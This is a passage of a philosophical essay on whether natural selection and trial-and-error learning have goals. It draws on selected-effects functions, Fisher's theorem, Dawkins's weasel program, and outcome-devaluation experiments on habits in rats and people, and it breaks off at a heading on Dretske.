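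Garson could exclude rocks and hoses because they are not alive. He offers his theory as an account of biological function, and he refers in his 2012 paper to a "biological population". But this would not explain why being kept for its effects gives a purpose to a synapse but not to a stone. Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, considered similar cases, such as drift along a shore sorting small pebbles from large ones. He thought, by contrast, that looking for a principled line between real functions and apparent ones was a waste of time. Garson's own appeal to parity gives Lewens some support. If meeting the three demands is enough, anyone who wants to exclude the hard rocks has to show which demand they fail to meet.

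One alternative is to drop the requirement of a population and define selection as differential reinforcement, where a process promotes some items and suppresses others because of their effects. A gardener who leaves the flowers and pulls up the weeds is selecting in this sense. Selection doesn't require rivals. An exam can select the only person who enters for a prize, because that person would have failed with a worse performance. Some bacteria swim straight while the concentration of food is rising and tumble into a new random direction when it falls. On this view, their swimming would have the purpose of reaching food, whatever their evolutionary history. The regulation of blood sugar would be another case.

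This definition excludes the rocks only if we add that selection needs a separate mechanism to promote and suppress things, which the bacterium has and the beach lacks. But natural selection has no such mechanism. Cold winters and wolves affect which hares survive, but they aren't parts of a device for sorting hares. Under a theory that always required a separate mechanism, hearts would not get functions from natural selection. We also couldn't tell from regulation alone that the regulator itself had malfunctioned. If a pancreas starts responding to the wrong level of glucose, we can call this a malfunction only by referring to another regulator or to the history of the species.

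### Does selection replace purpose or explain it?

In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), Skinner grouped natural selection with operant conditioning and the evolution of cultures. He argued that in all three, past consequences explain what people had attributed to purposes. For example, a rat presses a lever because earlier presses were followed by food. The food it is about to get has no influence on the press, even though we say that the rat presses in order to get it. Since the earlier results explain the behaviour, Skinner thought we could stop talking about purpose.

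Wimsatt, as quoted by Garson, concluded from the same processes that selection "appears to be at the core of teleology". On this view, Skinner had described what purpose is and had no reason to discard the concept.

Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, agrees with Skinner that a theory of intelligence must not rely on an intelligent part that it leaves unexplained. If a rat finds the right lever because something clever inside it works out where the food is, we still have to explain the clever thing. The law of effect avoids this problem, as natural selection does, because neither producing variants nor keeping the successful ones needs any intelligence. Dennett wants to show how purposes and beliefs could arise from steps that involve neither, rather than to dismiss them as illusions.

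In the version of his essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) begins with animals whose responses natural selection has fixed. Animals that learn by reward adapt faster, but they have to try each action in the open, and a bad one can kill them. Dennett then imagines mutants with what he calls an inner environment, a part of the brain that responds to a possible action before the animal performs it and makes the action more or less likely. Mutants whose inner test favours harmful actions die out, but a few have one that mostly favours useful actions. These animals can discard a bad idea without suffering its consequences, and Dennett quotes Karl Popper's remark that this lets "our hypotheses … die in our stead". At this stage, he thinks, it makes sense to describe what the inner test selects as plans, expectations and beliefs, because of the part they normally play in a well-designed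 system for controlling behaviour. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) makes the larger claim that natural selection unites the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes Dennett as holding that a process of generating and testing underlies every adaptive improvement. Godfrey-Smith gives a large role to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that a bell meant food without having to try anything out. In the survey of invertebrates that Godfrey-Smith uses, researchers have found this kind of learning in many more groups than learning by reward. Dennett could reply that natural selection built the capacity for classical conditioning. Selection would then still be the original source of the improvement,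 but each new association would not be a result of trial and error.

T. L. Short, a philosopher who works on Charles Peirce, gave a different reason for taking purpose seriously. He argued that a mechanical cause is always a particular event, such as one pellet dropping, while an explanation by selection cites a general type of effect. For example, zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, and the explanation doesn't depend on any particular fly. Short held that this is what Aristotle meant by a final cause, and that Darwin's theory contains such causes without involving a mind.

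The same history can support both a mechanistic and a teleological explanation. A complete mechanistic account of the lever-pulling animal would list every pull, every pellet and every change in its synapses. On the teleological account, the animal pulls the lever because pulling brings food. That is true because of the events in the list, so the two accounts cannot conflict. The teleological account leaves out nearly all the detail, but it makes it easier to see that the animal would now be jumping if jumping had brought the food. Skinner was right that only past consequences affect what the animal does, but this counts against purpose only if purpose requires foresight, or the desires and beliefs that Taylor demanded.

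Much, but not all, of the disagreement between Skinner and Dennett is therefore about what to call the same facts. On the selected-effects theory, the lever press is also *supposed* to bring food. A sceptic can accept the whole history and deny this, because a thing that exists because it had a certain effect does not obviously exist in order to have that effect. A defender can answer that meeting the standard doesn't have to be good. A burglar can succeed at burglary without burglary being good, and a habit can likewise succeed or fail by the standard of the process that kept it, whether or not anyone should want it to succeed. This answers the worry that the theory covertly assumes values, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about rocks. A soft rock that wears away has not failed at anything, and a defender still has to explain why a synapse that stops working has failed.

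Even if the theory is right, the purpose belongs to the trait or habit that the process kept. That leaves open whether natural selection as a whole aims at anything.

### Traits that always occur together

A process can keep things that have a trait without keeping them because of that trait. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes and a series of partitions whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, since size is what let them through. The selected-effects theory depends on this distinction. Evolution has kept hearts that make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping is what helped their owners survive.

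In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that explanations by natural selection rely on the idea of "selection for" without justification. He observes that "selection for" depends on how we describe a trait. If every heart that pumps also thumps, animals with pumping hearts are the same animals as those with thumping hearts, so they leave the same number of offspring. Yet selection for pumping is supposed to be different from selection for thumping. A dog breeder can select for one of two traits that always go together by having that trait in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor asks what could make it true that it selected for pumping. General laws about which traits win might do so, but he doubts there are any, since whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the animal and on where it lives.

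The objection applies to learning as well. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini claim in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that the theory of natural selection and Skinner's theory of conditioning are "virtually identical", since both propose essentially the same mechanisms under the same constraints. If an animal learns to pull a lever that squeaks every time it delivers a food pellet, the animal's history contains as many squeaks as pellets. On Fodor's argument, nothing in that history determines whether the animal learned to pull the lever for the food or for the squeak.

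The usual reply is that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that one of two traits can be the cause even if they always occur together. We can find out which one matters by changing one and holding the other fixed. Sober's toy would let through a small red ball but not a large green one. A patient with a failing heart can live with a silent pump in its place, but not with a loudspeaker that plays a heartbeat. An experimenter can oil the lever so it no longer squeaks, or leave the squeak and empty the dispenser. If animals would still learn to pull a silent lever that brought food, but not one that only squeaked, then pulling became more frequent because it brought food.

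We learn from these experiments which trait made the difference, but the experiments don't create that fact. Fodor's defenders can point out that nature never carried them out, that biologists have to do so afterwards, and that natural selection itself cannot distinguish pumping from thumping. But a cause can act without anyone distinguishing it from what accompanies it. Suppose a bridge collapses under a lorry, and every lorry heavy enough to break it happens to be red. The bridge collapsed because of the weight, whether or not any engineer ever compared a heavy blue lorry with a light red one.

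The reply also doesn't need the general laws that Fodor demands. It requires only that, in these animals and these surroundings, a change in how the heart pumped would have changed how many survived, while a change in its sound alone would not. Ordinary physiology can support that claim, even if there is no law that animals with stronger hearts always do better. Fodor is right about context, but his point shows only that a trait favoured in one place may not be favoured in another.

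This kind of test can separate the causes in the example of the rat with the red and blue things. If an experimenter painted some inedible things red, the "red" neuron would fire at them and the rat would bite, but the synapse would not have survived if no food had followed. If the experimenter instead painted the food blue, the neuron would not fire. So redness makes the neuron fire, while edibility explains why the synapse stayed. Garson and Papineau note that philosophers disagree about which of the two the synapse represents. The test doesn't settle that disagreement, because it is about meaning and both sides can accept the same causal facts.

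Interventions are less decisive when one effect leads to another. A heart pumps blood, the blood carries oxygen, and the oxygen keeps the animal alive long enough to breed. Blocking any of these steps would have prevented hearts from spreading, so each step passes the test and the heart has a series of functions instead of one. The lever's effects can be separated. Pulling it brings a pellet that tastes sweet and contains calories. Rats will also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value, so the sweet taste is enough to keep the habit going. Rats evolved their liking for sweetness when sweet things were usually nourishing. A rat that keeps pulling a saccharin lever gets the result it learned to pull for, but its liking for sweetness fails to lead it to nourishment, the purpose for which natural selection kept that liking.

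## Does natural selection itself have a goal?

Natural selection can give hearts the function of pumping without aiming at pumping or anything else. For selection itself to have a selected-effects function, as hearts do, it would have to have been selected over rival processes because of something it did, and there is no reason to think that happened. Some of the mechanisms that selection works with did evolve this way. For example, most organisms divide their chromosomes fairly between their sperm or egg cells, which makes it harder for one gene to gain at the expense of the rest. But fair division is a trait of organisms, so the function belongs to that trait and not to selection as a whole.

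A goal is also different from a function. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because only activities, behaviours and processes can have goals. Natural selection is a process, so we can ask whether it has a goal. Okasha answers that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution has a goal, although many of the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways.

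### Mother nature as an agent

Biologists often describe evolved things as if they had plans, saying, for example, that a cactus "wants" to survive and that its spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) separates two versions of this habit, as Wilson explains in a review of the book. One treats the products of selection as agents, and the other treats the process itself as an agent, with "mother nature" picking the best traits and throwing the others away. Okasha thinks the first version is often justified, while the second tends to go too far and cause confusion. Veit (2021) agrees in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, because talk of nature choosing has too often led people to think that selection is goal-directed. Hannah Rubin, however, has defended the second version.

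Even for organisms, Okasha sets a condition he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness, which is roughly its success in leaving offspring. In one of his examples, an ant infected with a liver fluke only partly meets this condition, because it still forages for its own benefit but also climbs grass for the fluke's. Every evening the ant climbs a blade and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

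Natural selection as a whole would do much worse on this test than the ant. It favours flukes that send ants up the grass and ants that resist. It makes wolves better at catching hares and hares better at escaping wolves. Wilson objects that people also have conflicting aims and are still agents, so unity must be a matter of degree. The infected ant may then pass, since most of what it does still serves one end. For selection to pass in the same way, we would need to find one thing that it promotes in flukes, ants, wolves and hares alike, and the obvious candidate is fitness.

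### Does selection maximise fitness?

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape in which height stands for a population's average fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. If this picture were right in general, selection would always increase average fitness, and high average fitness might seem to be its goal.

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher seemed to prove something like this. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, cannot be negative, so the theorem appeared to mean that fitness could never fall. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Other geneticists could derive the result only under special conditions, and many concluded that it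 was false.

Price (1972) argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that Fisher was right but that nearly everyone had misread him. The theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that is "due to natural selection", as Grafen puts it in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. That part equals the additive genetic variance. "Additive" means that the theorem counts each gene's effect separately and leaves out the effects of particular combinations. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, including the weather, crowding and other species.

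A simple population shows what this leaves out. Each animal meets one other at random, and the meeting determines how many offspring it has. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Two defectors have 1 each. Offspring behave as their parent did. If *p* is the share of cooperators, the average numbers of offspring are:

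- for a cooperator, 3*p*
- for a defector, 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*
- for the whole population, *p* × 3*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

A defector always has 1 + *p* more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors take over from any mixture. As they do, the population's average number of offspring falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, towards 1. Starting with 90 per cent cooperators, the population changes as follows.

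| Generation | Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Selection alone is changing this population, and average fitness falls in every generation, but Fisher's theorem still holds. After one generation, the share of cooperators has dropped from 90 to 84 per cent. If cooperators and defectors still had 2.70 and 4.60 offspring, the new mixture would average 3.00, up from 2.89. The theorem describes this rise. The variance in fitness at the start is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9² = 0.325, and dividing it by the average of 2.89 gives the rise of 0.11. (Fisher's own version treats time as continuous and doesn't need the division.) But there are now fewer cooperators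 to meet, so both types have fewer offspring than before, and the true average is 2.82. Fisher would have attributed this loss to the environment, because he held that a change in the proportions of genes "itself constitutes a change in the environment".

In Price's summary, selection always acts to make a species fitter for the conditions of an instant earlier. Because those conditions keep changing, the improvements need not accumulate when measured by a fixed standard, and average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. Fisher recognized this and expected average growth to stay close to zero, since a species whose numbers kept growing would overwhelm the earth and one whose numbers kept shrinking would die out. He was interested in the balance of forces that keeps it there.

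Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, rejects a reading of the theorem that someone who believes selection has a goal could adopt. On this reading, selection pushes towards higher fitness, but other influences hide the push, much as an aircraft's engines hide the pull of gravity. The example of the cooperators shows one reason this reading is unattractive. Gravity keeps pulling on an aircraft when its engines stop, but in the example the gain and the loss both come from the spread of defectors, so no population could have one without the other.

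Average fitness can fall even when an animal's fitness doesn't depend on what the others do. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring when combined with different ones. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness and the population settles far from any peak. Wright's picture works in some models, such as those with a single gene, random mating, and fixed differences in survival. Birch concludes that biologists should look for conditions like these and show that they held when a particular trait evolved, rather than expect a general law. On that view, selection sometimes raises average fitness for as long as it continues and sometimes lowers it, which we wouldn't expect if average fitness were its goal.

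The individual animals look more purposeful than the process. Once everyone defects, an animal that cooperated would have no offspring instead of one, so each defector is doing as well as it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The organisms in this example behave like agents maximising their own fitness, while selection has brought the population to its lowest possible average fitness. That supports Okasha's decision to distinguish the two kinds of agent. The biologist Andy Gardner has argued that Fisher's theorem identifies the individual organism as an agent whose agenda is to maximise its fitness. According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right, the goal belongs to the organism, not to selection.

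Selection doesn't always increase the share of defectors either. That share always rises in this population, but in a different game the share of some other type would rise. If three types beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the population may never settle. Selection always increases whatever it currently favours, but that is true of any selection process and doesn't identify a goal.

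### A program that contains its target

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program that does have a fixed target. It starts with a random string of letters and ends with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection works when it can build on earlier successes. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) turns the program into a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, one wheel for each letter of the phrase without its spaces.

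There are 26²³ possible settings, or about 3.5 × 10³². Someone who tried a new random setting every second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to find the phrase, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. In a cumulative search, any wheel that shows the right letter stays fixed. If only one wheel turns at a time, each needs 26 tries on average, so the whole phrase takes 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or about ten minutes. If all the wrong wheels turn together every second, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

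The cumulative search is faster because it gives credit for partial success. The target doesn't explain the difference, since both searches have the same target and check every attempt against it. An ordinary bicycle lock has a target too, but it gives a thief no sign that three of the four digits are correct. The program gives credit by comparing letters with the finished phrase, whereas natural selection favors a patch of light-sensitive skin because it helps an animal avoid shadows, whether or not the animal's descendants ever have eyes.

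Arthur denies that the target makes the model teleological, and points out that neither he nor Dawkins thinks evolution searches for a particular result. The model takes something complicated that already exists and estimates how long chance variation would take to reach it. This is a fair use of the program, since the time would be the same for any other string of 23 letters. But the program does have a goal that someone chose in advance. If a programmer replaced the phrase halfway through, some of the correct letters would become wrong, and the same procedure would start moving towards the new phrase.

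Because the target is fixed, a string with 12 correct letters is always better than one with 11, no matter what other strings exist, so improvements accumulate. The cooperators had no such fixed score, because the value of cooperating depended on how many others were doing it. The target also gives us a standard for failure, and we have no such standard for a population of defectors. A program that stops at "Methinks it is like a weasem" has got one letter wrong.

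The program still has no foresight. Arthur illustrates a harder kind of search with a word game in which HEAD becomes TAIL by changing one letter at a time, making a real word at each step: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The change from TEAL to TELL adds no correct letter. A program that kept only improvements would reject it, but a person who had TAIL in mind could make the change because it leads to TALL. So a process can have a built-in target and still be unable to plan a route to it.

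### Trends in evolution

Under McShea's field theory, a goal-directed system needs only persistence, plasticity and a guiding field, not a fixed target. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) argues that most of the long-term trends biologists have proposed would count as goal-directed to some degree. In these cases, the goal-directed system is a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants), and the field is the ecology around it.

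His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. More than 130,000 years ago, some of these rails settled on Aldabra, an island in the Seychelles that probably had no predators. Flying brought little benefit there, and wind could blow a flying bird out to sea, so the rails evolved to be flightless. Later the sea covered the island and they died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again, and their descendants also lost the ability to fly.

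McShea treats this repetition as plasticity, because the lineage reached the same end from starting points at different times. But the same species arrived at the same island each time, so the example mainly shows that similar causes had similar effects. A marble dropped twice from the same point on the rim of a bowl also reaches the bottom both times. McShea also appeals to convergence, which is better evidence because vision and flight have each evolved several times in lineages that started out very different.

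McShea does not count trends that follow from mathematics or logic alone as goal-directed. The variation within a group cannot fall below zero, so a group that starts with almost none can only stay the same or become more varied. No physical field causes this trend, so on his account it has no goal. But suppose that the first birds were about as small as a bird can be, and that any smaller ones died. Average size would then tend to rise as birds diversified, even if being large brought no advantage. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because the lower limit is physical. The two trends could look identical on a graph, so applying his account requires knowing what caused a trend as well as how it behaved.

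McShea's claim is also weaker than it may sound, because a goal-directed trend in his sense can fail, can have a very general goal, and involves no intention. A trend towards intelligence could end with the intelligence of an octopus or of an ant, just as wanting to eat does not determine what a person eats. McShea accepts that his theory describes natural selection in different words, and that it puts evolution in the same category as the marble in the bowl. Okasha rejects behavioural accounts partly because they count the marble as goal-directed, so he and McShea disagree more about how broadly to use the word "goal" than about how evolution works.

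McShea's behavioural signs of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, fit the population of cooperators and defectors quite well. It moves towards defection from any starting mixture, and moves back if someone adds more cooperators. So a process can be persistent and plastic while it lowers average fitness. It is less clear that a field guides the population. The rules of the meetings stay fixed, as his theory requires, but what an animal meets depends on the other members of its population, so its surroundings change as fast as the population does.

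### Excluding goals by definition

We could define natural selection as having no goal, rather than argue that it has none. A process would then be natural selection only if it had variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and nothing aimed it at its result. This no-teleology condition separates natural selection from breeding. If a farmer removes every dog that loses a lamb, the process is breeding, but if wolves kill the same dogs, it is natural selection. The remaining dogs leave the same puppies in both cases, so the condition depends on why the others were removed, not on how the population changed.

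The condition doesn't settle whether evolution is goal-directed, because its effect depends on what we mean by teleology. If teleology means a plan or an intention, evolution as biologists understand it easily meets the condition. If it means persistence and plasticity under the guidance of a field, the evolution of the rails on Aldabra fails the condition, and we could no longer say that natural selection made them flightless. But McShea could call the process something else and still ask whether it has a goal.

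### What would give a selection process a goal?

A written target matters most to accounts that locate the goal inside the process. Dawkins's program has limited feedback in the 1943 sense, because its count of correct letters determines what it keeps. It also stores information that leads to an end, as Mayr required, although he might have called it only an analogue because someone built it. Okasha thinks the best hope for a unified account of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. The target phrase in the program's memory could be such a state. Natural selection, however, has no stored description of future hares with which present ones could be compared.

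If a goal is a quantity that a process maximises, the process needs a fixed way of scoring, and a target is only one way to provide it. With one gene and constant differences in survival, a population's average fitness can rise although no one has specified where it should end up. McShea has a weaker requirement, that the surroundings stay the same long enough for a lineage to respond, and a slowly moving target would meet it. Taylor tied purpose to desire and belief, so on that view neither a target nor a score would be enough.

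On historical accounts, a selection process's purpose depends on where the process came from. Breeding has a derived purpose because farmers use it to get safer flocks. A selection process can also have a function that nobody gave it. When an animal has an infection, immune cells whose antibodies bind well to the microbe multiply more than the others, and small mutations in their descendants give the body new antibodies to test. Animals have this process because it protected their ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory its function is to fight infection. It can fight a microbe that no ancestor met, and it does so without a description of the right antibody.

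## Is an animal that learns by trial and error pursuing a goal?

When an animal learns by trial and error, the same animal produces the variants, experiences the results and changes because of them. If anything in the process has a goal, the animal is the obvious candidate. Psychologists have argued about whether it does since the 1890s. Since the early 1980s, they have had an experiment that can distinguish an animal acting to get a result from one acting only because earlier results were good.

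### From puzzle boxes to purposes

Much of Thorndike's evidence for the law of effect came from cats. He shut a hungry cat in a slatted wooden box with food outside. The door opened if the cat pulled a loop of string or pressed a treadle. At first the cat clawed and bit at the bars until it happened to open the door. Thorndike repeated this many times with the same cat, and its escape time fell from minutes to seconds, but unevenly, without the single sharp drop he would have expected if the cat had suddenly understood how the door opened. He concluded that escape and food had strengthened a connection between the sight of the box and the movement that had just worked, while connections to useless movements faded.

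*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes this connection as a bond between a situation and a response. When the animal meets the situation again, it responds reflexively. On this account, the food strengthens the bond but is not part of it, so a cat can learn to pull the loop without knowing that pulling leads to food.

Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, agreed that psychologists should study behaviour, but he thought behaviour was purposive. A rat in a maze keeps going until it reaches the food, and it finds better routes with practice. Tolman treated both as visible signs of purpose. They resemble McShea's persistence and plasticity and have the same weakness, because a machine can show them too. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the cybernetic account of purpose to Tolman's kind of behaviourism. He thinks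 the cyberneticists inherited its failure to distinguish clearly between a thing's own purpose and one given to it by its maker or user.

Tolman's stronger argument came from an experiment he and Charles Honzik published in 1930. For ten days some rats wandered through a maze with no food in it, and they improved only a little. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end. Almost at once, these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. If learning consisted only of rewards strengthening the responses just before them, ten days without reward should have taught the rats very little. Tolman inferred that they had learned the layout and used it once they had a reason to. The experiment shows that rats learn more than the law of effect allows, but it doesn't show that a rat rewarded for an action performs it in order to get the reward.

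### Spoiling the reward

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever that delivers sugar pellets. It may press because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, or because it knows that pressing brings pellets and it wants them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat wants pellets. They predict different behaviour if an experimenter makes the rat stop wanting pellets while it is away from the lever, then gives the lever back. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

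In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. For one group this was the food they had earned, and for a control group it was the other food.

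When the lever came back, pressing it delivered nothing. If pressing had still delivered the pellets, which the rat now disliked, it could have learned from them to press less. To press less without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

The rats that had been put off their earned food pressed less than the control rats, whether the two foods had been given on separate days or alternated within each session. In the alternating version, every rat had eaten both foods in every session, so a general dislike of the place should have affected both groups equally. Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

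Perez and Dickinson call behaviour goal-directed if it rests on a belief that an action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Taylor set much the same requirement for purpose when he denied that a torpedo has one. The devaluation test offers a way to look for such beliefs and desires in an animal that cannot describe them. The result shows that information about what pressing brings and the present value of that outcome together control how much the rat presses, though a sceptic may find "belief" and "desire" too strong for what the rat has.

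In 1982 Adams reported that the effect depends on how much the rats have practised. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation pressed less afterwards, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing much as if the food had not been devalued. Overtrained rats still dislike the pellets and, as Bouton points out, would reject one if offered it. The lever and the box now trigger the pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

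So trial and error can produce behaviour that isn't goal-directed in this sense. In 1985 Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the animal's training. On the selected-effects theory, the pressing is still for getting food, even though the devaluation test shows that the rat is not pressing in order to get it. These claims are compatible because the theory explains why the rat has the habit, while the test shows what controls it now.

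### How easily do habits form?

Devaluation usually reduces the rat's pressing without stopping it. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, presents this as a puzzle, because devaluation shouldn't affect a habit, and a rat whose pressing is goal-directed shouldn't keep pressing for food it doesn't want. He answers that a habitual process and a goal-directed process can control the same action at once. A press can then be partly for the pellet and partly a reaction to the lever.

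The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. According to Perez and Dickinson, several experimenters before 1981 had found no effect of devaluation, and all of them had rewarded their rats on an interval schedule. On this schedule, pressing the lever produces a reward only after some time has passed since the last one, as a flower needs time to refill with nectar. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a reward.

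The difference affects what a rat can learn about its own pressing. If *B* is the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of pellets per minute, then:

- on a ratio schedule, *Y* = *nB*, where *n* is the chance that a press pays out
- on an interval schedule, roughly *Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*), where *t* is the average interval in minutes and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment

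Suppose *n* is one sixth, *t* is half a minute and *a* is 1. At 10 presses a minute, both schedules give about 1.7 pellets a minute. If the rat doubles its pressing, the ratio schedule gives 3.3 pellets a minute, but the interval schedule gives only 1.8. A rat on the interval schedule has little evidence that its pressing makes a difference.

In 1983 Dickinson and others compared the schedules directly. They matched two groups of rats for the chance that a press would bring food, and then matched other groups for how often food arrived. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in rats trained on the ratio schedule. To explain this, Dickinson proposed that an animal learns what its action does by noticing that the results vary with the action. Overtrained rats press at a steady, high rate, so they no longer see what happens when they press less.

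Bouton's laboratory found that habits can be slow to form. Rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the pellets still reduced their pressing, although other procedures have produced habits after about 360 rewarded presses. About half the tones passed without a pellet. When rats could earn at least one pellet during every tone, extended training did produce a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can also reverse a habit, making the behaviour sensitive to its outcome again. The rat apparently still knows what pressing brings, even when that knowledge isn't controlling its behaviour.

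Behaviour doesn't always begin as purposeful and become automatic with practice. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were on average still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individual rats varied. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports no detectable sensitivity after two or eight sessions but clear sensitivity after sixteen, the reverse of the usual order.

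The evidence is even weaker for people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) found only one earlier experiment in which extra practice had produced habits in humans. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks, and those who had trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice, including two attempts to repeat that experiment, and failed every time.

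In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. A white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine, told the student, and watched whether the student still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The extra practice did not make these needless presses more common. This makes it risky to assume that a person who fails a devaluation test must have a strong habit, since poor goal-directed control could produce the same result. The experiment doesn't show that people lack habits, and 33 trials is very little practice compared with years of driving to work.

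Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, identify a more basic problem. Researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference between responses for a devalued reward and for one that is still good, but confusion, a lack of interest or a small group of animals can also produce that result. Averages can hide habits too. In a study of people by Pool and others, about two thirds of the participants responded about equally for the devalued food and the one they still wanted. The other third responded more for the food they still wanted, which made the group as a whole look goal-directed.

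Evidence from the brain makes it harder to dismiss habits as failed measurements. Watson and colleagues studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. They report that a rat's behaviour becomes habitual when the dorsomedial striatum stops working, and that habitual behaviour becomes goal-directed again when the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum stops working. Confusion or a lack of interest would not explain why disabling the dorsolateral striatum makes a rat more sensitive to the value of its food. Rewarded practice can therefore produce behaviour that doesn't depend on the value of its outcome, though less reliably than the early experiments suggested.

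### Stored values and models

Reinforcement learning researchers make a related distinction between "model-free" and "model-based" methods. A model-free learner records how well each action has worked. A model-based learner also learns what each action leads to, and uses this to work out which action is best.

A simple model-free learner might keep one number, *V*, for the value of pressing the lever. After each press, it moves *V* a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

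new *V* = old *V* + 0.1 × (reward − old *V*)

If a pellet is worth 1 and *V* starts at 0, *V* rises to 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and 0.995 after fifty. Suppose the learner then gets ill from eating pellets somewhere else, so that a pellet is now worth −1. *V* is still 0.995, because the learner has not pressed the lever since. In a test without pellets, the reward is 0 and *V* drops by a tenth with each press, but it would drop just as fast if pellets were still good, so this learner would fail the devaluation test. It could learn that pressing is now bad only by pressing the lever and getting a pellet.

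A model-based learner stores two facts: pressing the lever brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1. If illness changes the pellet's value to −1, the learner can combine the two facts to work out that pressing is now worth −1. It can then stop pressing without trying the lever again.

A rat whose lever pressing changes from goal-directed to habitual with training seems to need both kinds of control. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models behaviour as a combination of the two, and tests the model on a simulation of Adams's experiment. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have treated reproducing this change as a key test of such models.

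Watson and colleagues warn against simply equating habits with model-free learning. A model-free learner still compares actions by their value, even if those values are out of date. In a habit as psychologists define it, the situation triggers the response directly, without any comparison. Miller and others have proposed that both model-free and model-based reinforcement learning belong to goal-directed control, and that habits come from repetition alone. Reward would then contribute to a habit only by making the animal repeat the action. This proposal has little direct experimental support so far, but it would complicate the claim that habits persist because of their effects.

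The model-free learner also shows why we should ask separately about the goal of a search and the goal of its product. Over many presses, learning responds to results, so *V* would fall if the pellets became bad and the animal kept receiving them. But a single press depends only on the stored number. Learning can therefore keep correcting behaviour towards reward even though nothing that controls a particular press represents the pellet.

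### Dretske on learning and reasons

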